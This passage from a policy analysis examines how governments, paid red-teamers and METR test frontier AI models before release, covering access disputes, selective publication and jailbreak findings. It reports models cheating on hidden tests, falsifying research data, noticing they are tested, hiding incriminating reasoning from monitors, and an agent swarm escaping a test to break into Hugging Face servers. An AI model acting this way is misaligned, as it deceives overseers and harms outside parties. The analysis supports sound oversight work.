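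If the concern is security, it makes sense for the US to get a model first when it is unusually good at hacking, and for the British to get it once American systems are ready. But if the concern is that the companies are American, the US should go first every time, even with a harmless model.

The security argument has some merit. Every extra organisation with early access to a dangerous model adds a risk that something will go wrong, and AISI's agents acted against real people for up to three days before anyone noticed. The incident weakened AISI's case for being trusted that summer, whether or not officials considered it.

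But the same argument can be made for keeping AISI involved. The institute had repeatedly found ways past both companies' safeguards, and the companies had fixed many of them. If AISI finds fewer flaws before release, more will remain when attackers get the product, in the United States as well as Britain. If AISI has to wait for the US review, it also loses a day of testing for every day the review takes, unless the company delays its launch. AISI had already complained of too little time with Astra.

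The companies could in theory have refused the White House's request. But after the export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, neither had much reason to risk a similar dispute for the sake of a foreign government's tests.

### The reversal, and releases since

The hold was short. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had decided to let American developers give AISI early access again. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) called this a sign of a softer stance on international AI safety efforts. The next day Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, said that AISI would keep its pre-release access (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

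Narayan can speak for Britain's intentions, but the access depends on two American companies and on a White House that had changed its position within about two weeks. A new dispute could easily put that access in doubt again. In *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, Butcher (2026) described the reversal as a big win for Britain but predicted a fight, because the UK was preparing to call for tougher security measures and international regulation.

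The hold also overlapped with the end of AISI's pause. AISI stopped its July runs on the 28th and could resume most of its work around 1 October, but by then the White House had asked the companies to keep new models away. So for nearly eleven weeks, until 11 October, AISI either couldn't run its riskiest cyber tests or had no assured early access to the two companies' new models. AISI was partly to blame for the first problem and could fix it, but it could do very little about the second. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI relies on the companies' goodwill, and the September request showed that it also relies on Washington's.

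Since the reversal, AISI has tested at least one major new model, GPT-6.2 Astra, with its cyber safeguards off. In all 12 attempts, the model broke into the hardest simulated company network AISI has built, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The fastest attempt took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. No security team defended the network, and a set-up error gave the model a head start. After July, AISI had promised extra checks that its tasks were correctly specified, but this error suggests that the checks don't yet catch everything.

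Ordinary customers can't switch off OpenAI's safeguards, so the test is good evidence that the company is cooperating with AISI again. It is weaker evidence that pre-release testing has fully resumed. The results were public by 4 December, but customers already had the model by then, and AISI could have run the test before or after launch. The White House had objected only to sharing models before release, so the date AISI first got GPT-6.2 Astra would show much more about the reversal than the 12 successful attacks do.

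## What the US centre tests and what it publishes

The White House wanted American officials to see new models before British officials did. By then CAISI had testing agreements with five large American developers, and President Trump had ordered a framework that would give the government up to 30 days with a model before its release. CAISI has gained much more access to models since 2024, but it has published less and less about what it finds in American ones.

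### Agreements with five developers

The US institute signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, which led to the joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) said the two older partnerships were continuing under "updated MOUs" (memorandums of understanding). CAISI had renegotiated them to match the Commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan.

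The new agreements cover testing before and after release. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026), developers may supply models with safeguards reduced or removed, and CAISI can run tests in classified settings. Staff from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group that studies AI's risks to national security. CAISI shares information with developers so they can improve their products if they choose.

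"May" leaves open how often developers supply such versions. The best public evidence is CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model. For that assessment, CAISI ran Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with their system-level safeguards (the classifiers and other protections around the model) off, but left the trained refusals in place. So CAISI has had access to models from at least two companies without these system-level safeguards.

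*U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* noted that the administration didn't disclose the details of its agreements or what controls it might impose after a bad result. Later in May, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the Commerce Department took down the part of its website describing the three new agreements, without explaining why. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a developer can veto publication or how long CAISI gets with each model.

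### An order in public and a framework in private

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026) explains that the order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities. The agencies also had to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model" and design a voluntary framework for working with developers. The law firm Skadden, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), advised developers to consider allowing for up to 30 days of government access when planning a launch.

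CAISI isn't one of the three agencies. According to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the NSA runs the classified tests, and its director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers. A company might therefore submit a model for testing and not learn the results.

The order's tests also measure what a model can do, not whether its safeguards hold. Two models with equal hacking skill would get the same score even if an expert could jailbreak one in ten minutes and the other in seven hours. Thirty days would be a generous period for attacking safeguards, since AISI had only two or three days with the final version of Fable 5's safeguards. But no public description of the framework includes a plan to use the time that way.

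The 60 days ran out on 1 August. The administration reportedly finished the framework at about that time but didn't publish it. Tucker (2026) reported on 7 August, in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, that many details remained confidential. The text was still unreleased on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that officials were still refusing to release it.

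Keeping the classified tasks secret is reasonable, because developers could train on published tasks and attackers might get ideas from them. But this doesn't explain why the administration can't publish the procedure, including how long the government gets for testing, who sees the results and what happens if officials don't like them.

### When the tester's government can block a release

Trump's order rules out any licensing requirement (Alston & Bird, *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*, 2026). Yet within four weeks of his signing it, the administration had restricted the newest models of both leading developers. It issued the directive against Fable 5 on 12 June, and on 26 June OpenAI confirmed that it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of organisations that the federal government had vetted.

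OpenAI hadn't planned to restrict the model, according to a Politico account relayed in PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*. It paused the rollout at the White House's request, in consultation with two of its offices. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reported that OpenAI said this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default, but that complying was the best way to get the model to more people.

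Critics argued that the voluntary system was really a licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) made this argument on the day of OpenAI's announcement, and the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) later called the system voluntary "in name only". Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) took a similar view.

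The legal objection to this description is that a president can't create a licensing system by order. Just Security explained that the administration would need an existing law or a new one, and that courts would quickly stop a permit scheme that had neither. But the administration didn't need the order in June, because it used existing export control powers against Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to a request. A company could refuse such a request or sue over a directive, but it would earn nothing from a product kept off the market during the lawsuit.

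A stronger reason for caution is that both cases came before the administration had finished the framework, so they show what officials were willing to do in June, not how the framework works now. But in September the White House asked for new models to be kept from AISI until Washington had reviewed them, which suggests that officials had come to expect a review. On this evidence I'd call it a permission system, but not quite a licensing system, because licence applicants can normally read the criteria and appeal. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that approval had become "opaque" and "almost vibes-based".

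All this changes what a developer risks by giving CAISI access. Suppose the owner of the cooking chatbot invites someone from the town council to look for ways past its dessert safeguards. If the council has no power over chatbots, the owner can safely share half-finished versions and a list of known flaws, because whatever the visitor finds is free advice. If the council can shut the chatbot down, the same discovery could cost the owner a month of sales. The owner may still invite the visitor, because refusing would look suspicious, but now has a reason to show only the polished version.

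In 2025 Anthropic gave government testers early prototypes and its own list of known flaws. A developer that wanted to share less would cut back this kind of sharing first, though there is no public evidence that any developer has done so. After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic promised the government more access than before, but it was trying to get its models back on the market at the time. Officials can also see a model earlier without being told what worries the people who built it.

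CAISI can't block a release itself. But it belongs to the department that issued the Fable 5 directive, and the TRAINS Taskforce brings in testers from other agencies, so a developer that shows CAISI a flaw can't assume that only CAISI will know about it.

The threat of a block has advantages too. When AISI finds a jailbreak, it can only hope that the company fixes it, whereas a company that ignores the US government might have its product blocked. But the rules are unpublished, so developers have to guess what result would lead to a block. The threat would improve safeguards most if they knew in advance, because they could then test for that result and fix the problem before launch.

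Another risk is that the public, knowing that the US government can stop a release, will take every release as a sign that the model passed its review. But if the review measured only hacking ability, nobody in government has vouched for the safeguards.

### Two reports on American models, five on Chinese

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. CAISI and its predecessor had published reports on five, or about one in eight. The share is somewhat higher if the DeepSeek report, which covers three models, counts as several evaluations. Two more reports followed in July.

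| Report | Published | Safeguard results for the main model? | Safeguard results for American comparison models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with AISI | November 2024 | Yes | Not applicable |
| OpenAI's o1, with AISI | December 2024 | No | No |
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | No | No |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | No | No |
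| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K3, with AISI | July 2026 | Yes, without a rate | No |

Three of the five reports on Chinese models include safeguard results, compared with one of the two on American models. Both reports on American models date from 2024, and the centre has published none devoted to an American model since it became CAISI in June 2025.

The widest gap appeared in CAISI's 2025 report, which compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. CAISI gave the models overtly malicious requests along with a common jailbreaking technique. R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, responded to 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The American rates ranged from 5% to 12%, according to TechRepublic's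 *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

CAISI also tested agent hijacking, another name for indirect prompt injection. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow planted instructions as those running on leading American models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

The difference between 94% and 8% is too large to be due to chance. But the 8% rate is for a common technique, and an expert would probably have succeeded much more often, since AISI was still finding universal jailbreaks in every system it attacked.

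CAISI staff wrote 30 requests for help with hacking, each with a clearly malicious purpose, for the *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). They tried 30 public jailbreaks and kept the most effective one for each model. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests with or without a jailbreak, and the best jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed. With only 30 requests, answering one more changes a model's refusal rate by more than three percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

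GLM-5.2 refused far less often when the request did not state a malicious purpose. CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building an exploit for a known flaw in Chrome's software, and it never refused. With only ten tasks, the true refusal rate could be as high as about 30%, but even that would be weak protection. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models, though CAISI did not assess whether the answers were correct.

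None of 31 public hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2 in any of the scenarios. CAISI then used an automated system that kept developing new attacks against each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks for longer than other open-weight models but not for as long as the American ones.

CAISI tested the American products with their classifiers on, as the public gets them, and ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers with nothing added. This fairly compares what users get, since someone who downloads GLM-5.2 gets no classifier, but it doesn't show that the American models' own training is better. CAISI acknowledged that Z.ai's hosted service might behave differently. The GLM-5.2 results are a lower bound on misuse, because anyone with the weights can remove the refusals.

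The report on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has the least detail on safeguards. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or offensive operations, but gave no refusal rate. This matters because the model was capable enough to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, though the network had no defenders. The institutes ran the American models with their system-level safeguards off, so the assessment can't show which models had better safeguards.

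The other two reports on Chinese models do not cover safeguards. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro for ability and cost, and CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking for ability and for how closely its answers followed the Chinese government's positions.

### Is this selective disclosure?

The imbalance almost disappears if you count models instead of reports. About nine American models have some published safeguard result (Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the comparison models in the DeepSeek and GLM-5.2 reports), compared with about seven Chinese models. But the results CAISI has published on American models since 2024 come mostly from standard requests and public jailbreaks. When its experts found ways to take over ChatGPT Agent and helped find universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's classifiers, the companies published the details.

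CAISI needs nobody's permission to test an open-weight model, and it downloaded GLM-5.2 from a public website. That could be an innocent explanation, but it doesn't account for gpt-oss, an open-weight American model that appeared only as a comparison. Open weights weren't strictly necessary either, because the two institutes published their Kimi K3 results four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights.

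Another explanation is that American developers share unreleased models in confidence, and might stop if CAISI published embarrassing results. This probably explains much of the silence about tests before release. It can't explain the lack of reports on released products, which CAISI already tests in their public form for its comparisons. Another federal body has been willing to name such products. *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, found that safeguards on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had failed to stop its investigators from developing detailed attack plans.

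The simplest explanation for the five reports is that CAISI was following the AI Action Plan, which directed it to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. If so, CAISI's staff need not have decided to protect American companies, but somebody above them chose whose results the public would see. Commerce Secretary Lutnick presented the DeepSeek report as proof that "American AI dominates".

There is some evidence against a campaign to make Chinese models look bad. A former State Department official recalled in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results went unpublished for months while Commerce Department leaders hesitated. An effective campaign would have published them quickly. CAISI also publishes findings that favour Chinese developers. It found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper to run than a comparable American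 model on five of seven benchmarks, and GLM-5.2 more resistant to hijacking than its open-weight rivals. CAISI seems to be selective about which models it reports on, not about which numbers it includes in each report.

The timing of CAISI's reports in 2026 looks worse. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report of 9 June that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration implemented the new order. CAISI nevertheless released assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 on 17 July and Kimi K3 on 23 July, but published no report on an American model in those weeks. Either officials lifted the pause for a while or it never covered Chinese models.

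The centre has stopped publishing test results but still issues guidance, so reporting in November that it had stopped publishing its research was slightly too broad. In October it published NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which recommends, among other things, that organisations share information publicly after they lose control of an AI agent. On 24 November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on a draft about testing methods.

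The charge that CAISI discloses its findings selectively is largely fair, judged by the effect on readers. They learn that Chinese models have weaker safeguards against common attacks, which is probably true, but not how well American safeguards resist CAISI's best testers, even though CAISI knows this. CAISI's motive is much less clear. Until this year, AISI's published evaluations covered only American systems, and nobody takes that as evidence that Britain was protecting China.

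### Who decides what CAISI publishes

CAISI's leaders have had little time to defend a publication policy. In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. According to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026), Burns had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, and officials objected to the Anthropic connection while the administration was in a dispute with the company. Burns had given up Anthropic equity to take the job. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and by November the head of NIST was also running the centre.

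Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report on 12 October that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, said officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It cited two former officials who wouldn't give their names. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre.

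Critics worry that political staff could change or suppress findings to please the industry. Others argue that a small office gains influence, and perhaps money, from being close to the president. CAISI could use both. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, and *Test, Standardize, Restrict* estimates that $60 million would pay for regular testing.

Support for publishing extends to the administration's own party. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House asking it to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible", because other researchers build on it (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He also praised the centre for exposing security flaws in DeepSeek's models. Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped.

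## Testers paid by the developer

If AISI or CAISI withholds a test result, that is a government's decision. Firms and non-profits that test a model for its developer have usually signed a contract that gives the developer control over what they publish. OpenAI is the easiest developer to study because it has published parts of its contracts.

### What testers sign

OpenAI chooses its external testers. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), it says it works with organisations that have deep expertise, but it gives no selection criteria. The post describes three kinds of outside work. Some organisations run their own tests of dangerous abilities. Others review OpenAI's methods, which makes sense when few outsiders have the computing power to repeat an experiment. Individual experts try the model on problems from their own field and fill in surveys. The post treats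 red-teaming of safeguards as separate work, so firms that do it may sign somewhat different terms.

OpenAI offers to pay all of these assessors in money, credits for using its models, or both, and some decline. Payment never depends on the result, so a tester doesn't earn more for an assessment by reporting favorably. But a firm that depends on red-teaming for its income still has a reason to stay on good terms with the few companies that buy it, so that they hire it again. There is no public evidence that OpenAI has dropped a tester for finding too much. Testers also have some incentive to find problems, because a red team that never finds any isn't worth hiring.

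Testers sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Under one contract extract, a tester may publish non-commercial research only after OpenAI has approved it in writing. Anything learned from an unreleased model is confidential, including the tester's own results. Another extract makes the contract's terms confidential too, so a tester can't disclose them without OpenAI's permission.

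OpenAI also released a looser version, which lets researchers publish non-commercial results without approval if they obtained them from a publicly available version of the model. Most other information stops being confidential after two years, by which time the model is usually obsolete. OpenAI called the extracts illustrative and didn't say which testers had signed which version.

Suppose the owner of the cooking chatbot hires a pastry cook on the looser terms. In October the cook gets a prototype to write out a trifle recipe. The owner fixes the flaw and launches the chatbot in November. The cook may now publish any attack that works on the public version, but the trifle attack doesn't, so the cook still needs the owner's approval to publish the prototype result. A developer therefore has the most control over news of flaws it fixed before launch. It has the same control over results from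 tests with the safeguards off, because the public never gets that version.

Findings that embarrass a developer do get published. FAR.AI tested GPT-5 with OpenAI and reported in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* that it had fully bypassed all of the model's real-time safeguards. It added that OpenAI had fixed the vulnerability before release, and that the new safeguards protected better against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse than those of older models such as o3. The bypass finding doesn't cover account bans and other checks that happen after the conversation.

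Most readers see outside findings only as summaries that OpenAI writes in the system card. OpenAI's best reporting of outside findings was for gpt-oss, its open-weight model. Outside reviewers spent several weeks examining how OpenAI had estimated the worst that someone could do by retraining the model. OpenAI then recorded which of their recommendations it had adopted and explained why it had rejected the rest. This lets readers know there was a disagreement, even if they don't find OpenAI's reasons convincing.

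### GPT-6 Astra's outside testers

OpenAI's many outside testers for GPT-6 Astra included AISI and four private red-teaming organisations: Gray Swan, Irregular, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. The table gives one main result for each, as OpenAI reported it in the system card.

| Tester | What it measured | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
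| Four unnamed organisations | Jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria | None | Not given |
| SecureBio | Harmful biology requests refused | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Gray Swan | Planted instructions that worked within 15 attempts | 8.5% | 27.0% |
| Apollo Research | Runs in which the model falsified data | 17 of 10,000 | 36 of 100 |
| Irregular | Hacking challenges solved | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |

The jailbreak result bears most directly on the safeguards and is also the hardest to interpret. The four organisations had better access than customers because they could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked them. A jailbreak counted only if it unlocked something that OpenAI's policies prohibit without making the model much less capable. For cyber jailbreaks, OpenAI checked capability with ExploitBench, a set of exploit-writing tasks.

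These are sensible criteria, but OpenAI didn't publish the cut-offs, the hours the testers spent or the number of attacks that fell short. Its own searches for new techniques found jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, which OpenAI says it has mitigated. Its red team may have succeeded because it could often read the model's reasoning and the company's internal safeguard policies. It's also possible that the outside firms found similar attacks that didn't qualify. Either way, four firms finding no qualifying attacks is weak reassurance for a customer when the developer, with better access, found jailbreaks that worked.

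Readers can partly check OpenAI's summary of SecureBio's work, because SecureBio has published its own report on Sol. The Astra card shows refusals of high-risk requests rising from 66.2% to 82.9%. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the best models on this test refuse over 90%. Assuming those models haven't improved since, the rise took Astra from far behind them to somewhat behind. OpenAI's summary leaves out the 90% figure, and without it the rise looks like a clear success. OpenAI did report that Astra also refused more harmless requests, about 5% compared with 1% for Sol.

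In OpenAI's own biology test, 99.8% of Astra's responses to the most severe requests were rated safe, a much better result. The two tests use different requests, and SecureBio may want models to refuse some things that OpenAI's policy allows. OpenAI tested the model's own responses, while SecureBio tested a configuration with safeguards, which should have raised its figure. The gap therefore probably comes from the requests or the grading, which is a good reason to have an outsider write the questions.

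OpenAI switched off its biology classifiers for SecureBio's pre-release tests of Sol, because those tests measured what the model could do. SecureBio tested the safeguards only after OpenAI had given Sol to a limited set of organisations, so the 66% figure came too late to affect that first release.

Gray Swan's result suggests that OpenAI's internal tests overstate how much Astra has improved. Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks from its competitions, and their success rate fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, roughly a threefold improvement. In OpenAI's own test of planted instructions, the share of attacks that Astra resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the success rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, an 18-fold improvement.

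Gray Swan allowed 15 attempts per scenario, while OpenAI's figures are per attempt, but this explains little of the difference. If attempts were independent, OpenAI's rates would imply that 15 attempts succeed about 44% of the time against the older model and 3% against Astra, which is still a 14-fold improvement. A more likely explanation is that OpenAI tested with GPT-Red, an automated attacker it had also used to train Astra, and that some of what Astra learned didn't carry over to attacks people had written for a competition.

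OpenAI's contractor Irregular tested Astra's hacking ability but not its safeguards, and saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI still placed Astra at its "Critical" level, partly because its own staff had watched the model break into a hardened browser and operating system. OpenAI reached a more worrying conclusion than Irregular did, which is some evidence that it doesn't use outside testers just to make its models look safe.

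Irregular has had the same kind of accident as AISI. In a post about incidents at outside testers, OpenAI disclosed that an error in Irregular's set-up gave models access to the public internet during hacking tests that Irregular had meant to isolate. For the Astra tests, Irregular reported using environments with no public internet access.

### How long testers get

Apollo had access to Astra for three days, but had fast access to a version with visible reasoning for only two. In one test, the model worked on simulated research into AI welfare and could falsify the data. Astra did so in 0.17% of runs and Sol in 36%, which looks like a very large improvement.

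Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at a higher one. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo believed the low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence about whether the model was aligned. To its credit, OpenAI printed that judgement in the card, but not in the overview at the top, where it called Astra better aligned than Sol.

Complaints about short testing go back at least to spring 2025. Before that, more than 100 outside red-teamers had several months with successive versions of GPT-4o, according to OpenAI's entry in OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. METR got an early version of GPT-4.5 a week before its release, according to a note preserved by Longterm Wiki. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing to days, and METR noted that it had only a short time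 with o3. These cases involve different testers doing different jobs, so they don't prove a steady decline in testing time.

Even a short test can show that safeguards fail. AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before the launch, some of them within hours, according to the security vendor Penligent's summary of the system card. But three days is very little time for Apollo to work out whether a model that often suspects it is being tested would behave the same way outside a test.

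OpenAI publishes more about its own testing effort than about the effort of its outside testers. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) opens by describing the safeguard testing as more intensive than for any earlier release. The same summary reports over 700,000 GPU-hours for OpenAI's automated search for universal jailbreaks, but gives no figure for the outside testers. For Astra, OpenAI estimated that one part of its automated red-teaming had used 200,000 GPU-hours, but gave no hours or dates for the four outside organisations.

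### What METR could and couldn't check

METR has been unusually open about the terms of its work. In June 2026 it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, focusing on the model's abilities. METR (2026) lists what OpenAI provided: the final model, a version without refusals, the model's raw reasoning, a set-up guide, and updated answers to a questionnaire about key safety claims. At the top of the report, METR warns that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text.

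In a footnote, METR says it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that OpenAI's review would look for confidential information and wouldn't judge METR's conclusions about risk. METR says it changed no conclusions and didn't soften its tone. However, OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR asked readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

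OpenAI's public description of its reviews is broader than this understanding because it includes factual accuracy. A company that disliked a finding about risk could call it inaccurate, and METR could then rely only on an informal promise. Nothing suggests that this happened with Sol. METR thinks it is reasonable for developers to check reports for trade secrets, and it supports trying this kind of evaluation before anyone builds a formal oversight system.

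METR also had trouble with its main measurement, which estimates how long a task can be, in hours of skilled human work, before a model's success rate falls to 50%. Sol cheated on these tasks more than any public model METR had tested in the same way, for example by finding out what a hidden test would check. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted it as success. METR didn't consider either number robust.

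METR concluded that OpenAI's model Sol couldn't fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion is probably right, but part of the evidence came from the company whose model METR was checking.

The most important thing METR couldn't verify was whether OpenAI's monitoring catches a model that tries to hide what it is doing. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed Sol misbehaving and shared the incidents, because a company that catches obvious misbehaviour would probably catch worse. But METR warned that if a later model misbehaved much less, it might only have learned to avoid detection. It wrote that testing a model before release can't settle the question, and that doing so takes deep access to the developer's internal systems.

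Astra came out ten weeks later and fits the warning closely. OpenAI flagged about half as much serious misbehaviour in Astra as in Sol, but found that Astra was less likely to reveal incriminating information in its reasoning. OpenAI argues that Astra is better aligned, and its tests support this to some extent, but neither those tests nor Apollo's three days of testing can rule out METR's worry.

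More access helps testers. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI answered what METR called an "assurance checklist". METR wrote in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that the answers increased its confidence that the test results weren't misleading. In a June 2026 progress report, METR (2026) described a broader project that assessed a company's risks instead of a single model. METR said the depth of its access let it state a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. It now prefers periodic assessments of this kind to tests at each launch.

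METR takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations but uses donated computing credits, according to Longterm Wiki. If the credits come from the developers it tests, OpenAI's post would count them as compensation. They're a weak incentive to favor a developer, though, because a tester that spends them on running the tests makes no profit. METR depends on developers much more for access and information than for money.

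### The October dismissals

In October 2026 that dependence became the subject of a public dispute. OpenAI had disclosed in July that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. About a month later, OpenAI fired three members of its safety team. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's own investigation of the incident, and Korbak was METR's technical contact (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

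OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it didn't connect the firings to METR or Hugging Face. In a statement quoted in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It hasn't published what each researcher did.

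Korbak, who wrote that "talking to METR was my job," gave a different account. Korbak said OpenAI had explained in conversation, but not in writing, that the reason was how Korbak communicated with METR.

The third researcher, Jasmine Wang, said OpenAI's stated reason for the firing was that Wang had accessed an executive's email. Wang said the company had granted this access for recruiting and then failed to act on a request to remove it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

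In a joint letter of 8 October, the three denied leaking concerns about monitoring Astra to the news site The Information and denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. They also worried that OpenAI would use the firings to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access.

Outsiders can't tell who is right, and the accounts don't entirely conflict. Korbak's job may have been to talk to METR, and Korbak may also have told METR something that company rules didn't allow. A company that shares secrets with auditors needs rules about who can share what. The public evidence doesn't justify concluding that OpenAI punished anyone for helping METR, and neither account indicates that METR has lost its access.

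The dispute shows that METR's work depends on people whom its agreement with OpenAI may not protect. METR can ask for a list of internal incidents, but an employee has to compile it, and METR can't easily tell whether something is missing. If OpenAI's staff believe that a careless sentence to METR could get them fired, they will tell METR less. This could happen even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because employees who don't know what conduct OpenAI objected to will be more cautious than they need to be. OpenAI could reduce the problem by publishing rules on what its staff may tell outside auditors.

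### Prizes for jailbreaks

OpenAI also runs a standing bug bounty for safety problems, but it excludes jailbreaks that only get a model to be rude or to give information anyone could find with a search engine. The company handles some more dangerous categories through separate programmes that researchers have to apply for.

OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak in a test of biological misuse of GPT-5.5. The jailbreak had to be a single prompt that got answers to all five of OpenAI's test questions without triggering moderation. Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026) reported that testing would run from 28 April to 27 July and that only the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding product, was in scope. If nobody won the prize, that would therefore be little evidence about GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT, where the safeguards may differ.

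The prize wouldn't buy much expert time, since only the first winner gets the full amount. If 50 equally skilled people entered and one was certain to win, each would win $500 on average. That might be enough to attract people who hope for a quick success, but probably not to pay for weeks of work. OpenAI could also choose to make smaller awards for partial successes.

Participants had to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering their prompts, the model's answers and their findings, according to TokenFeed. Keeping the prompts secret is reasonable, because a working one would help people misuse the model. But the agreement also seems to stop participants from saying publicly whether they succeeded, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the outcome. OpenAI could announce how many people tried and whether anyone won without helping attackers.

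## Public rankings by outside testers

FAR.AI published its AI Security Leaderboard in July 2026 without needing any developer's approval. It ranks four leading models by what an attacker would pay to find a reliable jailbreak. xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the testers' attempts.

### Fifteen hundred attacks on four models

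FAR.AI combined 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, into 1,500 attacks (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). Software assembled 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together the other 500. The attacks targeted 360 harmful requests, split evenly between chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber misuse. The harmful purpose was plain in half of the requests. The rest were for technical details with little legitimate use, and outside specialists reviewed these.

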